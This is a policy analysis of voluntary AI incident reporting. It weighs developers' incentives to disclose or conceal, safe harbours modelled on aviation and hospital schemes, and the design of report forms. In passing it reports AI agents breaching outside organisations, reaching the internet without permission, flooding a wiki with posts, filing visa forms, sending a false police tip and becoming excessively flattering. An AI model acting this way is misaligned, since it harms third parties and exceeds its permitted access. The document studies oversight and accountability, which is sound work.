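Suppose that penalties are a firm's only cost and that staying silent carries a one-in-five chance of paying 30. The firm would rather report and pay a certain penalty of 5.9, because silence would cost it 6 on average. Since it still pays nearly as much on average, it keeps nearly the same reason to prevent incidents. The main argument against generous safe harbours is that full immunity would also get the firm to report but would remove that reason.

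For AI developers, however, penalties are only part of R, which is what a firm loses by reporting. If R is 10 and 8 of that comes from customers and the press, even complete immunity from penalties leaves R at 8, above the threshold of 6. Self-reporting also requires a firm to know what it did, and a developer that hasn't read its logs may not know.

### What developers stand to lose and gain

Planned share offerings gave AI developers stronger reasons both to report and to stay silent in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a listing, and it published its incidents between that submission and its prospectus of 26 October. OpenAI was moving towards a listing at about the same pace, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A firm about to sell shares has a reason to avoid bad news,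 but US investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out material facts, so a listing raises S as well as R. Anthropic's disclosures show that a planned listing does not guarantee silence, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the listing hastened or delayed them.

Anthropic was unusually frank about risk in general in its prospectus. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's earlier prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

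Securities law is still a poor substitute for incident reporting, because it bases disclosure on what matters to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. An incident that cost the company $10 million would be about 0.001% of that. The false tip to the Philadelphia police mattered to the police, but it would hardly have changed the value of a share.

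Litigation discourages firms from investigating as well as from reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, says that firms and insurers that want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. The paper reports signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without safe harbours developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but it is consistent with the search formula, in which a written finding that a court can later demand raises the cost of looking.

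*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a protection that addresses this directly by reducing penalties for firms that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. A firm that had not looked would get no reduction. Whether this is enough depends on the values involved. In the example with R at 5 and q at 0.2, searching would be worthwhile only if U exceeded 35, which is more than the 30 that the firm pays for deliberate silence.

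Competition gives firms a reason to withhold the details that make a report useful. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, tools and level of autonomy, along with message histories and execution logs where these exist. Such a report would help other developers prevent a repeat, but it would also show a rival how the agent works. The paper treats this conflict with intellectual property as an open research question. Some of the experts also worried about leaks from the reporting system and attacks on it, so a firm has to consider the receiving body's security as well as its intentions.

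The cost of a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. News of an incident would probably affect customers similarly. Boston 25 News also quotes Anthropic's warning that an incident involving any one developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

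That shared exposure gives developers a reason to help one another prevent incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters have a common interest in reducing, or when they come with safe harbours or other incentives. A developer that reports a flaw in software every developer uses loses little and benefits if the others fix it. A firm has less reason to report that its own agent broke into a hospital, because it would take most of the blame for an incident that mainly its rivals would learn from. Fear of regulation can even lead the whole industry to want such reports kept private.

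Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that only developers that contribute information should receive it. If access to other firms' reports is worth G to a developer, it reports when R − G is less than q × S. If R is 10 and q × S is 6, G has to exceed 4. This reciprocity should therefore work best for reports with a low R, such as warnings about vulnerabilities. But because it rewards any contribution, a developer could keep its access by sharing a few harmless findings while withholding a serious incident, unless the receiving body checks.

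A summary of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* by IAPS, a research institute whose staff helped write the paper, describes other incentives. One is a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. If a developer lost its bond only when someone discovered its silence, the bond would add to S, and q would still reduce its effect. At a q of 0.2, a firm with a reporting cost of 10 would report only if the bond exceeded 20.

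A more private benefit of disclosing before someone else does is that the firm avoids being accused of concealment and gives the first explanation. In October, the TechRadar article still repeated Anthropic's July explanation of its breaches, although the company had withdrawn much of it by then. An early account therefore helps the firm even when it turns out to be wrong, so a receiving body has reason to encourage early reports without treating their explanations as settled.

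Developers generally have the most reason to report an incident when an outsider is already close to discovering the truth. When only the developer can see the incident, reporting it brings immediate legal and commercial costs, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### How a business survey differs

The US payroll survey also depends on firms that are often reluctant to spend time on it, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics gets enough responses to publish a figure every month. Comparing the survey's conditions with those of AI reporting shows how much of that success a new body receiving AI reports could copy.

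| Condition | US payroll survey | Voluntary AI incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to answer | None under federal law, though a few states require it | None by definition, though some laws separately require reports of serious incidents |
| Confidentiality | Federal law protects the answers, and officials who disclose them can go to prison | Depends on the channel |
| Use for enforcement | Federal law restricts the answers to statistical purposes | No general bar |
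| Number of respondents | More than 100,000 employers | A handful of leading developers |
| Stake in the published figure | One employer's answer barely moves the total, and readers never see it | Readers can often guess whose incident it was, and the count can affect reputation and share price |
| Who verifies | The bureau compares the survey each year with employers' unemployment insurance tax records | Nobody holds a comparable independent record |

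The legal duty explains less of the difference than one might expect, because the payroll survey is also voluntary under federal law. Confidentiality and the bar on enforcement keep R close to the effort of filling in the form. An employer also has little to gain from a false answer, such as reporting 40 employees instead of 50.

A new law could give AI developers the same confidentiality, but they would still be easier to identify because there are so few of them. Kolt and colleagues' framework includes de-identified reports. Removing a firm's name usually hides it among 100,000 employers, but among half a dozen developers, a reader who knows which test the agent was taking, or roughly how capable the model was, may need only one more detail to identify the firm. A receiving body could hide more by combining reports into totals, but a total based on three incidents at two firms would still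 reveal a lot.

Employers also know how many people are on their payroll because they pay them. A developer may have millions of transcripts that nobody has read, so even an honest developer can report the wrong number of incidents. Developers have to decide whether to search for incidents, and practices copied from the survey won't address that decision because employers don't have to make a similar one.

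Official statistics can be unreliable when the respondent has a stake in the result. EU governments report their own budget deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and EU rules limit those deficits to 3% of national output. In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be 12.5%, when the previous government had forecast 3.7%. After further corrections, Eurostat put it at 15.4% in November 2010. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed weak statistical methods and failures in the institutions responsible for the figures.

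Greece had a legal duty to report throughout. Eurostat repeatedly questioned its figures but lacked the power to examine the underlying accounts. The EU gave Eurostat stronger audit powers in 2010 and allowed fines for misreported figures in 2011. In 2015 it used this power to fine Spain about €19 million because the Valencia region had hidden health spending. Even honest revision carried legal risk, since Greece's chief statistician, who had overseen the corrections, later faced prosecution at home.

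The case suggests that making AI reports compulsory would not be enough if nobody could check them. A deficit is also easier to uncover than an AI incident, because a government has to borrow the money and its lenders keep records. An AI agent's intrusion may leave no evidence outside the developer once the victim's logs expire.

Police figures in England and Wales had a similar weakness. For years politicians and managers judged police forces by whether recorded crime was falling, and the forces themselves did the recording. In 2014 government inspectors estimated that the forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. Recorded crime then rose as forces improved their recording. Statisticians could tell that this explained much of the rise because a separate household survey asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police.

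### Why the firm that searches hardest can look worst

AI developers are in the same position as those police forces, but there is no household survey to correct the impression their counts give. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in their logs. One reviews 80% of its logs and reports 16 incidents, and the other reviews 10% and reports 2. The firm that reviews more appears eight times as dangerous, although both are equally dangerous. Dividing each count by the share of logs reviewed gives 20 for both, provided that incidents are as frequent in the unreviewed logs as in the reviewed ones.

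The counts for 2026 carry the same risk. Readers can't tell from the known cases whose models misbehave more unless they know how widely each developer searched. Lemieux and Abouzeid decline to estimate how often such behaviour occurs because disclosure determined which cases they could study. The AI Security Institute's 122 runs avoid part of the problem because the same outside observer examined models from both companies.

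A firm that searches for incidents and discloses them can look worse even in its own documents. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after "recent incident disclosures", probably including its own, although it wrote that its arguments likely still supported a rating of "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the higher rating reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence. The caution is reasonable, because a company that failed to notice incidents for months should be less sure of its other judgements. But a developer that had never searched would have had less reason to doubt itself and might not have raised its rating.

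If customers, investors and officials punish higher counts, developers learn to search less. In the search formula, the extra blame raises R for each incident found, while a firm that does not look still faces consequences only when an incident comes out by accident. A receiving body can reduce this effect by giving credit for searching, so that a firm reporting 16 incidents from a wide review is judged more favourably than one reporting 2 from a narrow review.

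*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) analyses a related problem among banks that look for money laundering. A bank that flags more cases has more investigations to support and may reveal information to competitors. The paper proposes a formula that credits a bank when its reports match what later proves true, with more credit as the number of confirmed cases grows. Honest reporting is then in a bank's interest under certain conditions. One condition is that audits, subpoenas or later defaults trigger investigations regardless of what any single bank reports. AI reporting does not yet meet this condition, and perhaps nobody would have investigated Anthropic's breaches if the company had not searched for them itself.

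## Choose who receives the reports and what protection they carry

How much a report can hurt the firm that files it depends partly on who reads it and what they may do with it. Anyone setting up a body to receive reports therefore has to decide whether a regulator should run it, whether it should belong to government or industry, whether it should keep the names of those who report, and what legal protection it can offer. These choices affect one another. For example, an industry body can promise confidentiality by contract, but it can't stop a court from demanding the reports.

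*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes a system by seven dimensions. The right-hand column describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on each one.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
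|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees or governments | Pilots and other aviation workers submit, NASA receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Anything short of an accident |
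| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information sharing and public disclosure |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a firm that expects a fine will not volunteer information. Regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run voluntary ones. A regulator may also not want to invite reports that could make its own oversight look poor. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each goal. However, they deliberately chose industries with well-developed reporting, so their cases are better evidence of how established systems work than of whether a new one would succeed.

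Reporting to a regulator can expose a developer to investigation. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which oversees developers of the most capable models, about the Hugging Face breach. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. Other developers might decide not to report doubtful cases. But this breach was already public, so the office might have investigated anyway. A body without investigative powers also could not have forced OpenAI to supply the missing information.

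The number of recipients matters too. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem by taking reports at a single contact point and forwarding them to the right agency. AI developers could use a similar contact point. Fischer and Presta write that when OpenAI finally told Australia about the Medicare portal, it emailed a general public inbox.

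### How the US aviation system works

ASRS was created after a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974 because its crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over handling the reports the following year. The FAA pays for the system but normally sees only reports from which NASA has removed the names.

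A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes the event to NASA and gives contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience check the report for urgent hazards. If it describes an accident or a crime, they pass it to the responsible authorities with the name still attached.
3. The analysts may phone the reporter to fill in missing details.
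4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. It keeps no record of who filed, and it removes other identifying details from the report.
5. NASA adds reports to a public database, sends alerts about serious hazards to the FAA and industry, and explains common mistakes in a monthly bulletin called *CALLBACK*.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA will also waive the fine or licence suspension if it learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar. It can still record that a violation took place, and the waiver has four conditions:

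- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed within ten days of the event, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.

The ten-day limit makes pilots file before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything. If they could wait for a letter from the FAA, many would report only the violations it had already found.

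NASA's reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and Wei and Heim put the total since 1975 at more than two million. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter article, states that the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

NASA nevertheless warns users not to use its counts to measure how often something happens. People choose whether to file, and NASA does not verify their accounts. If the database contained 500 accurate reports of different runway errors in one year, at least 500 such errors occurred, but the true number could be 600 or 60,000. A rise the next year could come from more errors or from a campaign encouraging pilots to file. Even this widely admired voluntary scheme can therefore show how things go wrong but not how often, and an AI scheme with far fewer reporters is unlikely to do better from its reports alone.

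ASRS is also poorly suited to reports that will be revised, because once NASA has returned the strip, it can't ask the reporter what a later investigation found. This is acceptable for a pilot's account of a misheard instruction, which is usually complete when the pilot files it. But OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach changed for more than a month after the company's first statement. A body that receives AI incident reports should therefore store the reporter's identity separately, under strict access rules, and remove it only from what it shares.

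### Hospitals in the United States and aviation in Europe

A 2005 federal law created patient safety organisations, which US hospitals can report to. These are often private bodies, and the federal health department lists them once they certify that they meet its requirements. The rules generally exclude health insurers and bodies that license or regulate hospitals. A hospital signs a contract with a patient safety organisation and sends it reports and analyses of errors. The organisation knows which hospital it is dealing with, so it can ask questions and receive corrections later.

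The law makes this material confidential and privileged. A patient who sues the hospital generally can't obtain it or use it in court, and anyone who discloses it unlawfully risks a fine. A narrow exception covers evidence of a crime. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law protected them from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. What physicians actually do may differ from what they told the survey.

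The privilege protects the hospital's analysis but not the underlying facts. The patient can still get the medical record, and a nurse can still testify about what happened. The hospital also can't protect an existing document by sending a copy to the organisation.

In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required a hospital to keep, even though the hospital had placed them in its patient safety system. AI developers could face the same problem if they prepared one document for both California's mandatory scheme and a voluntary federal one. A law creating a similar privilege for AI would need to specify which documents it covered.

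The European Union chose a different model for aviation. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and some others to report listed types of event, and provides voluntary channels for other reports. Most people report to their employer, which passes the report to the national authority. The authority enters it, without personal details, in a database, and it then goes to a shared European repository. The general public can't search that repository, unlike NASA's database.

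The reports therefore reach regulators, and to compensate, the regulation restricts how the reports may be used. Authorities may use the information only to improve safety, not to assign blame. If they know about an accidental breach of the rules only because someone reported it, they may not bring proceedings over it. Employers may not punish staff because of a report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Aviation specialists call this approach "just culture".

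The FAA's waiver is useful mainly when the FAA has independent evidence, whereas the European protection applies when the report is the only source. AI incidents often leave no trace that outsiders can find, so the European wording would protect developers in a large share of cases, and its exceptions would matter a great deal. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, lawyers could argue at length about whether OpenAI had disregarded an obvious risk by resuming its tests after the warnings of May, June and July.

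### How the AI channels compare

The four main channels for AI developers offer much weaker protection than these older schemes.

| | Frontier Model Forum | NIST and NSA | White House task force | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Other member firms | A specialised centre at each agency | Federal officials, but no agency named yet | An independent exchange |
| Scope | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm | Control incidents and near misses | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | Security incidents and near misses |
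| Confidentiality | Sharing among members only | No promise reported | Not settled | Reports are confidential |
| Legal protection | No immunity from regulators or lawsuits | No promise reported | Under discussion for critical infrastructure | No immunity, and existing legal duties remain |
| Onward sharing | Possible exchanges with governments | Firms themselves should inform the public where appropriate | Not settled | Notice to affected organisations, and published lessons |
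| Status | Pilot, as of May 2026 | Open since 16 October | In design | Draft, open for comment |

Of the recipients in the table, NIST is the most like NASA, because it writes standards but doesn't enforce them. NSA isn't a regulator either, but it collects intelligence, which may worry developers with foreign customers. The Vanguard USA, a news site, describes the agencies' ten practices in detail but mentions no promise about confidentiality or enforcement. NIST could offer some confidentiality, although public-records law limits what any federal agency can keep secret. It could not grant immunity by itself. NASA doesn't either; the FAA does, because it is the agency that would otherwise impose the penalty.

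AI developers have no single equivalent of the FAA. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A federal agency's promise of protection would not have stopped a state lawsuit or a claim by Hugging Face. Only legislation could bind the courts as the patient safety law does. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. Congress could make reports to such a hub privileged, which an agency can't do alone.

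The White House task force wants to encourage reports but also promises to police the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's earlier AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. Emil Michael is now designing a process for reports to federal officials. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said in October that Americans want government to be "the cop on the beat". He also said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. That gives firms little reason to confide in the same office about minor incidents, though it may be good policy for serious ones.

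On 12 November the task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. Such protection would help a bank attacked by an AI agent, but not necessarily the agent's developer. The most recent news is that administration officials met on 3 December with the companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but none for incident reporting.

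Developers may already get some protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits over sharing technical details of cyber threats, but not from lawsuits over the break-ins themselves. Firms that share with the federal government generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a report sent only to NIST or NSA might not qualify. The act would also do little to protect reports of incidents that involve no cyber threat, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. As of November, it was due to expire in December.

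SAFE has the most detailed proposal for an industry-run scheme. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, to draft it. Hugging Face's involvement gave at least one victim of an AI agent a say. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings. But several of the drafters sell security products, and SAFE would recommend security controls, so its governing board would need rules on conflicts of interest.

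The draft is strict about what members must report. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes its rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member would have to report an incident even if it believed the environment was simulated. This would clearly cover Anthropic's breaches, in which the models had been told they were in a simulation. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind SAFE, so the rules would not apply to the two firms with the most known incidents. In early September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed the draft as a request for comments.

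SAFE also gives governments little influence. Accascina, the pilot who compared it with ASRS in CircleID, notes that governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The firm involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers in publishing, but it would not have the final say. This rule makes sense for any of the four channels, because a firm may in good faith mistake a risk to its reputation for a risk to the public.

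The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement gives information to other developers, who are best able to use it because they run similar tests. But outsiders can't see what the members have shared or withheld, so the arrangement can't serve as a public record of incidents.

### Whether the aviation model fits AI developers

Immunity may attract developers less than it attracts pilots, because outsiders are less likely to discover what an AI agent did. But pilots also tell ASRS about things no controller could see, such as fatigue or a misread instrument, and Wei and Heim cite research showing that ASRS has produced information unavailable elsewhere. So some people report without the threat of discovery, particularly when filing is easy and has few downsides.

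Governments can also make AI incidents more visible. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. OpenAI has named four evaluators, including METR, and promised them access to internal systems, including its monitoring systems for some assessments. These evaluators could do part of what radar does in aviation, although they will see only what their access allows.

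Auditors also depend on the developers they assess. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An expert panel advising the state's governor suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own.

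A reporting scheme modelled on ASRS can still attract few participants. The Federal Railroad Administration created one for near misses on American railways, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Railway employees can take part only if their company has joined, whereas pilots can file with ASRS without asking their airline. AI reporting could also attract few participants if it depended on each developer's consent. Wei and Heim also doubt that the aviation model will transfer to AI, partly because AI developers compete over technical information, and partly because unions help to run some of the FAA's other programmes and AI workers have almost none.

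A more fundamental difference is that ASRS protects a person who made a mistake, while AI schemes would mostly protect companies. A pilot who briefly enters the wrong airspace has usually harmed nobody, and ASRS gives no protection for accidents. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar estimates that about half of the roughly 30 disclosed AI cases reached an outside party. Those parties may want compensation, or at least an explanation. An AI scheme that closely copied the aviation rules would protect reports of near misses, but probably not reports of the breaches that have caused the most concern.

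The FAA's separate programme for companies may be a better model. An airline that finds it has broken a rule can avoid a fine if it reports the violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and carries out a fix that the FAA accepts. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's competence.

Anthropic's April breaches might have met most of these conditions. Anthropic found them itself, stopped its cybersecurity tests and disclosed what had happened. But an authority would still have had to judge its competence and its fix. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the authorities already knew about the intrusion but not who was responsible. An AI version of the programme would need a rule on whether identifying the culprit counts as a new disclosure.

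### Protecting employees

An engineer may want to report something the company would rather keep quiet. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A confidential channel to an outside body would have given those employees another way to report it, though nobody can know whether they would have used it or if it would have changed anything.

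Unlike pilots, AI engineers don't need a licence that they could fear losing. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, so their protection has to come from employment and contract law. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and the governor's panel would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. This could help people at outside testing firms such as Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner.

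Legal protection won't remove all the risk. Wei and Heim cite evidence that fear of identification persists even in anonymous systems. If only five engineers knew about a failed test, their manager might guess who reported it. Unless the danger is immediate, a receiving body could reduce this risk by waiting before it contacts the company. It could also ask about a group of tests instead of only the one in the report.

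Outside researchers also lack legal protection when they look for flaws, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The paper offers wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. Developers could adopt it quickly because it needs no new law, but each could decide what to promise and later change the terms.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

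A safe harbour can stop others from using a report against the developer that filed it, while leaving the developer responsible for the damage. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer reports the break-in to the receiving body and admits that its staff had dismissed an alarm. Under this kind of safe harbour, the hospital could not use that report in court, but it could still sue, rely on its own records and demand the developer's original logs.

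The main benefit of protection is more candid reports. Without it, the firm's lawyers might delete the sentence about the dismissed alarm, which could be the most useful part for other developers. But the firm still has to pay for the damage and suffers the bad publicity, so protection will do more to improve reports from firms that were already willing to file than to persuade others to start. To attract those other firms, governments would probably also have to reduce the penalties for firms that report.

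SAFE's draft does nearly the opposite. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence that members would have to preserve after an incident, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals. The draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so they could seek this evidence in a lawsuit. That is fair to victims, but firms would have to keep better evidence against themselves without any legal protection for the report. They might respond by keeping less, and Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies do this when they expect litigation.

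Protection should therefore depend on how the firm behaves after it finds the incident. A reasonable set of conditions would require the firm to:

- notify the organisations affected, so that they can protect themselves and seek compensation
- preserve the original logs, which remain available to courts
- correct the report when it learns something new
- fix the cause and let someone independent check the fix

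Under the third condition, a firm should lose its protection if it knowingly files a false report, but not if it corrects an honest mistake, because that would give it a reason to leave the mistake in place. The safe harbour should also exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, as the aviation schemes do in different words. The receiving body should tell firms in advance which reports it will pass to regulators, as NASA does with accidents and crimes.

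GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which makes sense because nobody yet knows how AI developers would respond to them. Near misses would be the easiest place to start because they leave no victims to compensate. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also told Infosecurity Magazine that they would be SAFE's most valuable material, because nobody publishes what happened when an agent tested a boundary and failed. A pilot could compare the number and detail of reports before and after the protection took effect. It would also need to record how much of their logs the firms had searched, so that nobody mistakes the effect of extra searching for that of the safe harbour.

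## Write the report form and set the stages of reporting

Even with good legal protection, a developer will file late if the form requires facts the developer doesn't have yet. If the form requires too little, the receiving body can't tell whether anyone is still in danger. Staged filing deals with both problems because the first notice covers what a developer can know within a few days, and later reports add the rest.

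### What a first notice needs

A first report can be short. Under SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, a report covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Other forms are much longer. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes standard components covering the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context.

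Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD and CSET frameworks with the European Commission's report templates and find substantial differences in how they cover causes. The Commission first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to the final report. The OECD and CSET ask for a fuller analysis from the start. The OECD's form, for instance, distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

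The incidents of 2026 support the Commission's approach. Hugging Face's first guesses about the model behind its breach were wrong, and Anthropic changed its explanation of its own breaches within six weeks. Causes can be unclear even to the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI update that made a model excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. The first notice should therefore make the cause optional and label any answer "suspected".

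Sidhu and colleagues also offer their own template, which is a good starting point. The reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, the receiving body assigns an ID that links them, and the form records the time of submission automatically. For dates and numbers, the reporter says whether the answer is known, estimated or unknown.

The template needs two changes before it suits control incidents. It requires the reporter to choose a type of harm but has no option for "none", so Anthropic would have had to file its visa applications under "other". It also has only one detection date, although an incident may be recognized weeks after the first warning sign, as in the Hugging Face case. The form should ask for both dates.

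The form should also record the source of each date. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent may run across several computers whose clocks differ, and that the people involved may give different accounts of what happened.

The table shows one way to divide the fields. Its last column follows Ezell and colleagues' distinction between what belongs in a report and what a developer should keep for investigators who ask.

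| Subject | First notice | Update or final report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Organisation, role and a contact | Any change of contact | Names of the staff who handled the event |
| Event | What the system did, and whether it is still doing it | Full sequence of events | Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning |
| Dates | Start, first warning sign and recognition | End date, and corrections to earlier dates | Original alerts and messages |
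| System | Model and version | Tools, permissions and safeguards | System documentation, and access to the system |
| Effects | Outside parties known so far, and whether the developer has told them | Number affected, cost, and whether anyone can undo the harm | Correspondence with those affected |
| Cause | Optional, marked "suspected" | Contributing factors and the fix | Tests of possible causes |

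The form should define "end date", which Sidhu and colleagues note could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The first notice should also state how long the developer will keep its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues report that EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months in the cases it covers. Six months would have been too short for the first batch of visa forms, which Anthropic discovered more than a year after its model filed them.

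### "Unknown", "withheld" and "not applicable"

An empty field can mean that the developer doesn't know the answer, won't give it, or thinks the question doesn't apply to the incident. These meanings have very different consequences for anyone who analyses the reports.

Suppose that in 100 reports, the question "Did the agent use someone else's password?" gets 30 yeses, 30 noes and 40 blanks. If the blanks all concern systems that could not log in to anything, the question applies to 60 incidents and the share of yeses is 50%. If the developers don't know the answer, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they are withholding it, the true share is probably above 50%, because a developer has more reason to hide a yes than a no.

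The form should therefore reject blanks and offer three codes:

- **Unknown** means that the developer has no reliable answer. It should say whether it is still looking and when it expects to know.
- **Withheld** means that the developer has the answer but won't give it. It should state the reason, such as a trade secret or a police request, and whether it is withholding the answer from the public only or from the receiving body too.
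- **Not applicable** means that the question doesn't fit. A short explanation lets the receiving body spot misuse.

Sidhu and colleagues' template allows "unknown" in many fields but doesn't offer the other two codes. A voluntary scheme especially needs "withheld", because without it a firm that wants to protect a secret has to either falsely write "unknown" or not file.

### What counts as one incident

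A register can count agent actions, underlying failures or affected parties, and the totals may differ by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on the dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Those posts count as roughly 17,000 actions, but arguably as one failure and one affected website. The next table applies the three units to four cases.

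| Case | Agent actions | Failures | Outside parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | About 17,000 posts | 1 | 1 |
| Task summaries with unrelated instructions (OpenAI) | 27 summaries | 1 | 0 |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | 20 applications | 1 | 1 |
| Four breached organisations (Anthropic) | At least 4 break-ins | 1, if the same configuration error lay behind them all | 4 |
| **Total** | **About 17,050** | **4** | **6** |

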